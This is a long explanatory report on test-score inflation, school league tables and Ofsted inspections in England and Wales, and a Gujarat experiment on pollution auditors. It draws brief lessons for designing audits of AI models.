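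Texas pupils had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for black and Hispanic pupils. On the state test, the gains ranged from 0.31 for white pupils to 0.49 for the group that improved most. By the formula above, the inflation was about 0.18 for white pupils and up to 0.34 for the others.

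Results were better in fourth-grade maths, where Texas pupils' NAEP scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996. This was substantially more than in the country as a whole, so Texas pupils had clearly learned more maths. Their gains on the state test were larger still, but those gains covered 1994 to 1998, so the comparison is less exact.

The two tests also showed opposite trends in inequality. In fourth-grade reading, the gap between white and black pupils on NAEP was a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly more than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and shrinking. Reporting results separately for each group, as No Child Left Behind later required, can't correct this kind of error if schools prepare some groups for the test more intensively than others. But part of the narrowing may have occurred because some pupils were close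 to full marks and had little room to improve.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. They calculated correlations between the results, where 1 means that two sets of scores have a perfect linear relationship and 0 means that they have none. School averages on the added maths test and an added science test had a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation between the added maths test and the state maths test was only 0.02. A school's average on the state maths test was therefore almost useless for predicting its average on the other maths test. The correlation for individual pupils was 0.46, which suggests that the problem lay in comparing schools. Klein and colleagues declined to generalise from the 20 schools because they came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample.

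In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Brian Jacob, who co-wrote the main NAEP study of No Child Left Behind, found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

### Which questions pupils improved on in Chicago

Under Chicago's 1996 reform, pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and its staff could lose their jobs if it didn't improve. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002, working paper; published as an article in 2005) estimated the effects by projecting earlier trends forward and by comparing Chicago with other Midwestern cities. By 2000, scores on the Iowa test were about 0.30 standard deviations higher than expected in maths and 0.20 in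 reading.

Pupils also sat a state test that carried no direct penalties. Scores on it were rising before the reform and showed no comparable jump afterwards. Jacob measured those scores against the spread of school averages, and the Iowa scores against the spread of individual pupils, so subtracting one gain from the other would be meaningless. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, his summary for Education Next, he notes that the two tests showed roughly similar improvement over the decade as a whole. Comparing only the start and end would suggest that the gains were general, while accounting for the earlier trends would suggest that they were largely inflation. Jacob thought the data did not necessarily support either conclusion, because the tests differed in content and pupils may have shifted their effort from one to the other.

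He also compared answers to individual questions before and after the reform, which was possible because Chicago had used an identical form of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, but by only 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation and problem-solving. It rose by 5.7 points on questions about computing with fractions and barely rose on word problems with several steps. The Iowa test gave more weight to computation than the state test did, so a shift in teaching towards computation would explain much of the difference in results between the two tests.

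Reading scores improved about equally across question types, but they improved more towards the end of the test. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 points on the last fifth. Jacob attributes this to stamina, since pupils with more at stake concentrated for longer. Extra guessing could explain at most 10 to 15 per cent of the overall gains. Greater stamina may help pupils in later exams, but it is not an improvement if the score is meant to measure how well they read.

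### How schools raise scores without raising achievement

These gains come partly from schools changing what they teach. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) calls this "reallocation", which means moving time and other resources to match what the test covers. Schools can reallocate between subjects. Koretz and Barron found that elementary teachers in Kentucky adjusted the time they gave to maths and science according to which subject the state tested in each grade. In Chicago, maths and reading gains after the reform were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which did not count. Pupils still improved in science and social studies, though less than they might have.

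Reallocation within a subject is harder to see, because the published score still says "mathematics". Suppose a maths course has ten equally important topics and the test covers only four. Teachers spend more time on those four, where pupils improve by 10 points, and less on the other six, where they lose 5. The test shows a gain of 10 points. The average gain across the whole course is:

(4 × 10 − 6 × 5) / 10 = 1 point

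The pupils really have improved on the four tested topics, but these are no longer a fair sample of the ten.

Teachers can do this only if they can predict which topics will appear. In *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014), Jennings and Bearak found that pupils in New York and other states did better on questions about standards (the specific skills a state expects pupils to learn) that had made up a larger share of earlier tests. This suggests that teachers had directed lessons towards those standards. But test writers may have favoured skills that schools already taught well, so the association alone can't prove that teachers were responding to the test.

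Koretz and Béguin use "coaching" to mean concentrating on details of a test that are unimportant to the skill it is meant to measure. One preparation book for the Massachusetts test advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually had whole-number answers. A pupil who does this can answer the question without being able to find the side of any other right-angled triangle. Coaching therefore distorts the result even for a single topic, whereas reallocation distorts only the overall score. Scoring rules also encourage coaching because, according to one teacher, only what is in the rubrics gets done.

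Test writers repeat similar questions partly on purpose, because this makes it easier to keep tests equally difficult and compare results across years. Texas published its questions after each test and then wrote very similar ones for the following year. Examiners who want less predictable questions have to accept less comparable results or find another way to link the years.

### Detecting cheating

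Teachers can raise scores without changing how they teach, by altering answer sheets or giving pupils the answers. *Rotten Apples*, a 2003 paper by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, presents a method for detecting this kind of cheating. It looks for two signs in the same classroom. The first is an unusually large rise in scores followed by a poor result the next year, because the pupils hadn't learned the material. The second is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

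Either sign can have an innocent cause. An excellent teacher can produce a big jump in scores, but the pupils should keep much of what they learned. A class that has just studied a topic may answer several questions alike, but that doesn't explain a collapse in scores the following year. Jacob and Levitt estimated from the Chicago data that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The figure is a minimum because the method can miss a teacher who changes only a few answers or varies the changes between pupils.

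Cheating increased substantially after Chicago raised the stakes, but Jacob reports that the increase could explain only an extremely small part of the city's gains. Catching every cheat would therefore still have left the published scores inflated. Preventing cheating can be simpler than detecting it, for example by having people with no stake in the results give the test. NAEP used trained administrators of this kind, whereas Texas teachers gave the state test to their own pupils.

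### Self-monitoring assessments

A separate check test often isn't available. NAEP tests only a few grades, skips years and gives no results for individual schools, so it can show that a state's scores are inflated without showing where. Koretz and Béguin proposed a "self-monitoring assessment", a high-stakes test with the check built in. Some of its questions would be audit items, written to be less vulnerable to the preparation schools have been doing. Pupils would answer them in the same sitting as the ordinary questions and with the same motivation.

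Content audit items would cover parts of the curriculum that the test has routinely left out. Style audit items would cover familiar content in an unfamiliar way. If past tests had always shown graphs of rising lines, for example, an audit item might show a falling one. The examiner would then compare performance on the two kinds of question:

sign of inflation = gain on ordinary items − gain on audit items

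A gap in a single year is weak evidence, because the audit items may simply be harder. A gap that widens over time, or that is much larger in some schools than in others with similar pupils, is better evidence. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that fit into the methods testing programmes already use to link one year's results to the next. The idea is also practical because some state tests already contained questions that didn't count towards pupils' scores. Each Texas paper, for example, included unpublished trial questions for future years.

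Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) ran the first three trials, on maths tests in three grades, and reported them in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*. They chose settings where earlier research had documented inflation, to see whether the audit items could detect it. The items often behaved as expected, even though severe biases in the trials made inflation harder to find. This is encouraging evidence that the method can detect inflation, but testing it on known cases can't show how often it would indicate inflation where there is none.

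An audit item also loses its value once schools can predict it. If a school knew that next year's test would include falling lines, it could coach for those as well. Examiners therefore have to keep writing new items and vary them in ways teachers can't anticipate, and testers of AI models face the same problem when they write fresh test sets. However, having to coach for every variation might push teachers back towards the general skill. Koretz and Béguin hoped to reduce the incentive for inappropriate preparation as well as measure its effects.

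### The defence of high-stakes tests

Defenders of testing dispute how much inflation the comparisons show. The Nonpartisan Education Review objects that such studies don't control for differences in test content or in how schools administer the tests. In one Texas comparison, it says, the standards common to both tests covered only 61 per cent of the questions. This is a serious objection to treating every difference as inflation, but it has less force against the 1991 district study, in which pupils did worse on a test that the district had recently used.

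Defenders also argue that gains confined to the tested content can be worth having. Jacob criticises testing experts who dismiss such gains unless they extend to the whole subject. A child who learns to add fractions has learned something, even without improving at estimation. Low-achieving schools in Chicago even made progress on problem-solving and data analysis, and the city's scores on the low-stakes state test kept rising.

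If the trouble is that tests sample too little of a subject, better tests should reduce it. Brookings' *Teaching to the test* argues that teaching to the test should be less of a worry as tests improve. *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction* (Blazar and Pollard, 2017) describes how preparing pupils for a demanding test could improve teaching. A teacher who prepares pupils to write good essays because the test requires an essay is doing nothing wrong. But the problem remains if the essay questions are predictable. Demanding questions also take longer to answer, so a test of the same length can include fewer of them.

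The defenders' strongest argument is that problems are harder to detect without external tests. Schools neglected some pupils and subjects long before anyone attached stakes to scores, and parents had little way of finding out. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees federal education law, that yearly results for each group of pupils had drawn attention to achievement gaps within individual schools as well as across states. Researchers discovered score inflation by comparing one external test with another. If Texas had relied only on teachers' grades, nobody could have measured how much those grades exaggerated the state's progress.

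This supports keeping external tests, but not necessarily attaching heavy penalties to a single one. Klein and colleagues supported large-scale testing despite their findings in Texas. They suggested that states use one set of measures for decisions about individual pupils and another for judging schools and teachers, with outsiders giving the second set to samples of pupils. They also wanted states to run periodic check tests, so that dramatic gains would be independently verified before anyone celebrated them.

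## School league tables and inspection grades in England and Wales

American states and districts usually combined publication of school results with sanctions, so it is hard to tell what publication does by itself. A decision in Wales provides better evidence. From 1992 the government published yearly performance tables for secondary schools in England and Wales, and newspapers used them to rank schools in "league tables". In July 2001 the Welsh government, which had recently gained control of education, stopped publishing the tables, while England continued to publish them.

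### When Wales stopped publishing

Parents and newspapers lost the official comparison of Welsh schools, but little else changed. Pupils still sat GCSEs, the national exams for 16-year-olds. Inspections continued, and local authorities still collected each school's results and challenged schools about their weaknesses.

Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, concluded that the decision markedly reduced the effectiveness of Welsh schools relative to English ones. In the working paper behind that article, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010) matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 English schools that had similar results, poverty, funding and surroundings. They compared exam results from 2000 and 2001 with those from 2004 to 2008:

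effect = change in Wales − change in England

The share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above rose by 4.8 percentage points in the Welsh schools (from 49.8 to 54.6 per cent) and by 8.3 points in the English ones (from 46.4 to 54.7 per cent), so the effect was −3.5 points. It was −3.4 points after accounting for pupils' earlier test results, family poverty and school spending. The average Welsh pupil lost a total of 1.9 GCSE grades across all subjects. This is 0.23 standard deviations of school averages, or 0.09 standard deviations of individual pupils' scores, which the researchers liken to the effect of adding eight pupils to a class of 30.

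The loss fell on weaker schools. In the quarter of schools whose pupils had the lowest earlier results, the share of pupils with five good GCSEs was 7.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. There was no detectable effect in the top quarter, perhaps because local families already knew which schools were best and those schools were full.

Schools could still publish their own results, but the weaker ones tended not to. Twelve of Cardiff's 17 secondary schools published theirs, and the five that didn't had significantly lower results than the local average. In Plymouth, in England, six of 16 schools reported their results themselves, and all six were above average.

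If publication worked by helping parents choose, ending it should have had the most effect where schools compete for pupils. It didn't, so Burgess and colleagues suspect that public shame was the stronger influence. *Who wins and who loses from school accountability?* (Burgess, Propper and colleagues, 2005) reports that Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond found that, in the United States, publishing results had little effect unless consequences followed. English league tables did have consequences, because funding followed pupils and the government could replace a weak school's management. The Welsh experiment therefore shows what publication adds to a system that already monitors schools closely, not what it would do on its own.

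The estimate also rests on a single policy change, so anything else that helped English schools or held back Welsh ones after 2001 would distort it. The most awkward possibility is a new set of vocational qualifications that counted as GCSEs, which England introduced in 2005 and Wales in 2007. The estimated loss peaked between those dates, at 3.9 grades in 2006. Burgess and colleagues reply that these qualifications supplied only about 4 per cent of a middling English pupil's points. The loss was still 2.0 grades in 2008, after both countries had introduced the qualifications.

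They add that pupils' average GCSE score, which newspapers didn't use in ranking schools, suffered about as much as the headline figure, so gaming of the headline can't be the main explanation. However, the average also included vocational qualifications, so English schools could have raised it by entering pupils for more of them. The Education Policy Institute (2019) suggests that greater incentives in England might explain some of the gap. The data cover only exam results, so Welsh schools may have done better at things that exams don't measure.

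Wales reversed the policy in 2011. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* attributes the reversal partly to press coverage of these findings.

### Five good grades

The official tables contained many figures, but newspapers ranked schools on the share of pupils with five GCSEs at grade C or above. As under No Child Left Behind, schools gained most by raising the grades of pupils near the cut score, which in this case was the border between grades C and D. One headteacher told researchers, "We are very definitely targeting CD borderline pupils."

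Burgess, Propper and colleagues studied pupils who took their exams in 2002, and counted them as borderline if their test results at 14 gave them a 40 to 60 per cent chance of five good grades. In schools with more borderline pupils, the lowest-attaining pupils made modestly less progress, while the borderline pupils gained only a little. Every English school faced the tables, so the researchers had to compare schools with different mixes of pupils, which provides weaker evidence than the comparison with Wales.

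Schools could also change which exams their pupils took. From 1997 the tables counted a pass in a full intermediate GNVQ, a vocational course, as four good GCSEs, so a pupil who passed it needed only one more good grade to count as a success. *School accountability and fairness* (Burgess and Thomson, 2020) describes how Thomas Telford, a state school in Shropshire, reached an unprecedented 100 per cent success rate in 2000 after using the GNVQ and entering pupils early for maths.

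From 2006, the five good grades counted in the headline figure had to include English and maths, but schools could still use easier qualifications for the other three. Between 2006 and 2012, the average pupil's entries for one group of approved alternatives to GCSEs rose from the equivalent of 0.4 GCSEs to 3.9, while GCSE entries fell from 8.1 to 7.5. Some schools entered pupils for English or maths up to 12 times, often with different exam boards.

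After a government-commissioned review by Alison Wolf in 2011, ministers removed thousands of qualifications from the tables. Each remaining qualification could count as no more than one GCSE, and each pupil could count no more than two non-GCSE qualifications. The tables also began to count a pupil's first attempt instead of the best one. Entries for non-GCSE qualifications then declined. Whenever an examiner treats different tests as equivalent, those being tested have a reason to look for the easiest, and the Wolf changes removed much of the benefit of doing so.

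### Measuring progress instead

A pass rate partly reflects which pupils a school admits. Progress measures are meant to correct for this by comparing pupils with others who started at a similar level. Leckie and Goldstein's *The evolution of school league tables in England 1992-2016* lists four: value-added from 2002, contextual value-added from 2006, expected progress from 2011 and Progress 8 from 2016.

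The contextual version also adjusted for factors such as poverty, ethnicity and special educational needs. A new government dropped it because ministers believed it reinforced low expectations of disadvantaged pupils. Its replacement, expected progress, measured whether each pupil had improved by a set amount. This created a new group of borderline pupils, and PolicyBristol (2017) adds that the measure favoured pupils who already had high results.

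Progress 8 has no pass mark. It adds up a pupil's points in eight subject slots, with English and maths counting double, and compares the total with that of pupils who had similar results at the end of primary school:

pupil's score = (pupil's points − average points of similar pupils) / 10

If a pupil has 52 points and similar pupils average 47, the pupil's score is +0.5, or half a grade better in each subject. The school's score is the average of its pupils' scores. Raising a very weak pupil by one grade therefore helps the school as much as moving another pupil from D to C.

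Burgess and Thomson tested whether schools spread their attention more evenly after the change. They compared groups of pupils because England's exam regulator keeps grades comparable from year to year, which limits changes in the national average. Pupils below the borderline gained 0.06 standard deviations in GCSE English and maths relative to borderline pupils, and those above it gained 0.01. Results had started to shift after the government announced the measure but before it took effect, so they consider the evidence supportive rather than conclusive. Employers and colleges still wanted pupils to have a C in English and maths, which may explain why the effect was small.

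Progress 8 still rewards a school for removing pupils who are doing badly from its roll before the exams. In its 2026 white paper, the government promised to monitor pupil movements for signs of this. Chantler-Hicks and Dyson report in *Schools white paper* that offending schools would probably receive the lowest inspection grade. Progress 8 also ignores family background, so a school with many poor pupils may get a low score even if it teaches as well as others.

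The government has struggled to show readers how uncertain the scores are. It labels a school "average" if the margin of error around its progress score includes the national average. According to Schools Week's *DfE set to ditch 'average' labels for school progress scores*, two thirds of primary schools got this label. Small schools have wider margins, so a small school can have a higher score than a large one but a worse label. In February 2026 the education department proposed placing schools in bands instead, such as the top fifth, and showing three years of scores with a note on uncertainty. The bands would be easier to read but would separate schools whose results differ only by chance.

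### How Ofsted inspects and what a failing grade changes

Inspections can cover things that exam tables miss, such as children's safety and how a school is run. Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, sends a team into a school, usually for two days, to watch lessons, question staff and pupils, and check records. It normally phones the school on the working day before a routine visit, whereas before 2005 schools had weeks of notice. The short notice gives a school little time to stage a good impression, but staff have to stay ready for the call.

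Giving schools short notice of an inspection does not affect their exam results, because these already exist when the inspectors arrive. Under Ofsted's 2009 rules, a school could be rated outstanding for attainment only if over two thirds of its performance indicators were significantly above the national average. Inspection grades therefore partly repeated the league tables and were a poor independent check on them. Ofsted gave exam data a smaller role from 2019.

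Each school received one overall grade on a four-point scale: outstanding, good, satisfactory (later "requires improvement") or inadequate. Allen and Burgess (2012), in *How should we treat under-performing schools?*, used regression discontinuity to compare secondary schools that had just failed with schools that had just passed. The design was "fuzzy" because crossing the threshold changed a school's chance of failing but did not determine the result. The University of Bristol puts the later improvement at the failed schools at about 0.10 standard deviations of pupils' scores, close to the size of the Welsh loss, though lower-attaining pupils gained little. Results in compulsory subjects also improved, so switching pupils to easier courses does not explain the whole gain.

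Schools that fail an inspection might have improved anyway, because a school is more likely to fail after an unusually bad year and the next year will probably be closer to normal. An LSE blog article on inspections calls this "mean reversion". Iftikhar Hussain's *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (2015) addresses the problem by comparing primary schools that failed early enough in the school year to respond before the national tests with schools that failed after the tests. The early group did better, with large gains among low-attaining pupils and no sign of gaming. Hussain suggests that inspectors who look inside classrooms may discourage the gaming that test-based systems encourage.

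The two studies disagree about which pupils benefit. One possible reason is that secondary schools faced a league table that rewarded five good GCSEs, so they had little incentive to concentrate on their weakest pupils. Neither study can provide much evidence about schools far from failing. The Institute for Government (2023) still described the quantitative evidence that inspection raises standards as limited.

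### From one word to a report card

In 2022 Ofsted inspected a Berkshire primary school and downgraded the whole school from "outstanding" to "inadequate" because of problems in one area, safeguarding (the protection of children from harm). The headteacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life, and in 2023 a coroner ruled that the inspection had contributed to her death. England dropped single-word overall grades in 2024.

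Since November 2025, Ofsted has issued report cards with separate grades for areas such as achievement, inclusion, and leadership. The five grades are urgent improvement, needs attention, expected standard, strong standard and exceptional. Inspectors award a grade only if the school meets all the standards listed for it, a rule known as "secure fit". The lowest grade would still normally lead to government intervention.

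The first 100 schools had volunteered, so good results were likely. In *First report cards show Ofsted still requires improvement*, Scott, a retired headteacher, counted 659 grades, 56 per cent of them "expected standard" and 35 per cent "strong standard". Scott welcomes the extra detail but points out that readers can usually work out an overall verdict from the separate grades.

Ministers had promised "nuanced and granular" reports, but Tes' *Revealed* (2026) found that Ofsted had graded only 5 per cent of schools as having both strengths and weaknesses. If a school's grades nearly always agree, a parent learns little more from seven of them than from one. Most schools may be equally good at everything, or inspectors may be choosing the middle grade when in doubt, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

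Separate grades can also hide differences if each one covers too much. The report cards give a single grade for attendance and behaviour. In *Ofsted publishes first school report cards*, Chantler-Hicks describes a Hastings primary whose pupils behaved well but missed too much school. It was graded "needs attention", and its headteacher complained that the grade obscured the good behaviour.

The new grades may also reflect schools' intakes. Ofsted had carried out more than 3,000 inspections when *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reported that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to be downgraded. This could mean that inspectors make too little allowance for poverty, or that poorer children attend worse schools.

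It is still unclear whether parents can use the report cards. REF's *Raising attainment in schools* summarises earlier research on league tables, which found that some published measures led to much better school choices than picking at random, while others helped far less. A similar test of the report cards would show whether the extra grades help parents choose.

### What inspection does to staff

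The report cards have not removed the strain on staff. In an evaluation that Ofsted commissioned, almost nine in ten schools reported a negative effect on staff wellbeing, and half reported a significant one (Chantler-Hicks, *Nine in 10 schools report negative Ofsted wellbeing impact*, 2026). Ofsted welcomed the evaluation, and its chief inspector said the organisation was "on the right track", but headteachers' leaders disputed this (Tes, *Nearly 9 in 10 schools say Ofsted inspection impacted staff mental health*, 2026). These figures don't show whether inspections are more stressful than before.

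LBC's *Head teachers demand Government halts graded Ofsted inspections* reports a survey of more than 5,000 people by the headteachers' union NAHT, in which nearly three quarters of school leaders felt that inspection had been heading in a worse direction over the past year. The union's members may not be typical of all school leaders, and NAHT had already lost a court challenge to the new grades.

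After the coroner's ruling, Ofsted set up a wellbeing helpline and allowed headteachers to ask for a pause. John Hayes, a London headteacher who broke down during an inspection in January 2026, turned down a pause because he felt he and his staff couldn't go through it again. Chantler-Hicks adds in *‘An inspection reduced me to tears. Ofsted’s response was inadequate’* that his school ended up with good grades. The threat of a bad grade had therefore been enough to cause the distress.

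NAHT wants Ofsted to replace the grades with a short written account of each school's strengths and weaknesses. This would probably reduce the pressure but make schools harder to compare. When Wales stopped publishing official comparisons, pupils in the weakest schools lost the most. The effect might be smaller with written inspection reports, because they would still make failings public, whereas the Welsh government did not publish schools' exam results.

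## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat pollution experiment

English schools can't choose their Ofsted inspectors, but companies that need an audit usually choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please them. The best evidence on how much this distorts audits comes from a field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly, and they worked with the state's pollution regulator to create one (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

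### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring yearly environmental audits of highly polluting factories, because government inspections seemed to have failed. The experiment covered plants, mostly textile factories, that hired private audit firms. The auditors spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

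The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, needed fresh certification every two years, and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure. But plants could still choose lenient auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable, so it gave them only a cursory review. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them, but lost the case.

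### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
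| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, the same for every audit in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None | A random 20 per cent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges, which did not audit plants of this kind, made the repeat measurements. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew how likely a repeat was, but not which plants the colleges would visit.

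In the second year, the researchers used the repeats to calculate each auditor's error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied. The researchers therefore averaged the errors across pollutants and ranked the auditors. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000. Under this formula, however, overstating one pollutant can cancel out understating another.

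Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants audited under the old system. The auditors had no warning, and the results did not go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay, so the visits served as a check on the audits. The researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the sample was not strictly representative.

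### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulates, the small particles and droplets in chimney smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants above the limit, whereas repeat measurements found 59 per cent. Auditors also placed 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, a range that contained only 19 per cent of the repeat measurements.

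Readings can bunch below a limit for innocent reasons. Plants might cut pollution just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. In either case, the repeat measurements would have bunched there too, but they did not. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe figure without measuring.

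Plants knew the audit date in advance but not the date of the repeat measurements, so some may have cut their pollution for the auditor's visit, which could explain part of the gap between the two sets of readings. But it probably doesn't explain why so many readings fell in such a narrow range, and it doesn't explain why audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of the repeat readings at these plants were within the limit, compared with about 85 per cent of the auditors' readings. So auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 per cent of cases.

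### Fewer false reports and less pollution

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

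About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and most remained above it. These plants probably cut the most because an honest audit report put them at serious risk of sanctions, which was not true of plants slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit. It did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when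 the reading was above ten times the limit.

A few extreme readings account for much of the estimated fall in pollution. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine, because the plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The new system also did not get more plants to file audits. About three in ten filed none each year under either system. Some had closed or changed their products, but others risked a penalty. Some evidence suggests that especially dirty plants under the old system avoided filing, much as schools under test pressure had an incentive to keep weak pupils at home.

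### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment introduced the changes together, and its sample was too small to test each separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to work. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks a fifth of the readings. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the cost of the measurements. If the fee is higher but nobody checks the readings, the auditor may simply keep the extra money, or take a bribe as well.

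The timing of the changes gives some evidence about the effect of pay for accuracy. Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution than those under the old system from the start, before accuracy affected their pay, so the first three changes apparently had an effect. Their readings then declined during 2009 as plants cleaned up, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when pay for accuracy began. Readings under the old system did not jump. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed for these auditors at the new year could have caused the jump.

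Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat measurements also mattered. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked their work. But nobody knows whether random assignment alone would have worked, or whether repeat measurements would have been enough if plants had still chosen and paid their auditors. It is therefore hard to predict the effect of making only one change, such as having the state assign AI auditors, as a Californian proposal would.

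The experiment lasted only two years, and the college staff might have begun colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. It also didn't settle who would fund the central pool permanently, because the researchers had raised the money for the study. They tentatively estimated the extra costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300, though the costs exclude part of what plants spent on cleaning up. In a policy brief, Greenstone (2013) wrote that the team was working with the regulator to make the new system permanent.

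An AI audit could use repeat measurements too, with a second team rerunning a random share of the auditor's tests. The developer would have to keep the audited version of the model and the software around it available. Otherwise the two teams' results might differ only because the model had changed.

### Why more inspections did little

Regulators often respond to bad compliance by inspecting more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this in Gujarat over the same period, using the regulator's own inspectors instead of private auditors. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, 481 of 960 plants were randomly assigned to receive extra inspections. Each was guaranteed one in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose where the extra inspections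 went.

The number of inspections at these plants roughly doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Some plants that would have been just above the limit moved just below it, but pollution did not fall much at the others. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' own account of the study, most plants had already installed equipment that would have cut pollution sharply if they had used it.

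The extra inspections failed because they found many more plants at one or two times the limit, which the regulator rarely punished, but no more at five or ten times the limit. The regulator already knew where many of the worst polluters were. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

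If the regulator already knew the worst polluters, it is not obvious why honest audits would have made those plants clean up. One possible answer is that the regulator suspected these plants but lacked good measurements of them. The 2018 study found that the regulator's information was still poor, and Microeconomic Insights describes judging a plant's whole year from a couple of spot checks of about half an hour each. The audits took longer and covered three seasons. Another possibility is that the audit experiment overstates the effect, because its estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants.

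The researchers favour better information and milder but more certain penalties. They compare the existing system to impounding the cars of one in a hundred speeding drivers, which leaves everyone but the very fastest with little to fear. For AI audits, the study suggests that a fixed yearly schedule should leave auditors some time to investigate where they expect the worst problems. Repeating the same audit more often would do little if the likely findings carried no consequences.

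### Inspecting the auditors in company accounting

In the United States, listed companies still choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put these accountants under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former heads of the federal stock market regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the Act did not require it.

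*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect all of these auditors, but some governments barred its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection provided higher-quality audits than those who were not. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the countries that barred inspectors may also have differed in their laws and business practices.

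Investors seem to value the inspections. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that came under the new regime at different times and found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once it applied. The stronger reaction measures trust in the accounts, not their accuracy. Leuz (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, disclosed that he was an economic adviser to the board they studied and that Gipper was a research fellow there.

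Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would make it riskier for auditors to please the client but would not remove their incentive to do so. Random assignment would remove more of that incentive, though changing auditors every year is expensive when each one has to learn a complicated business. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for several years.

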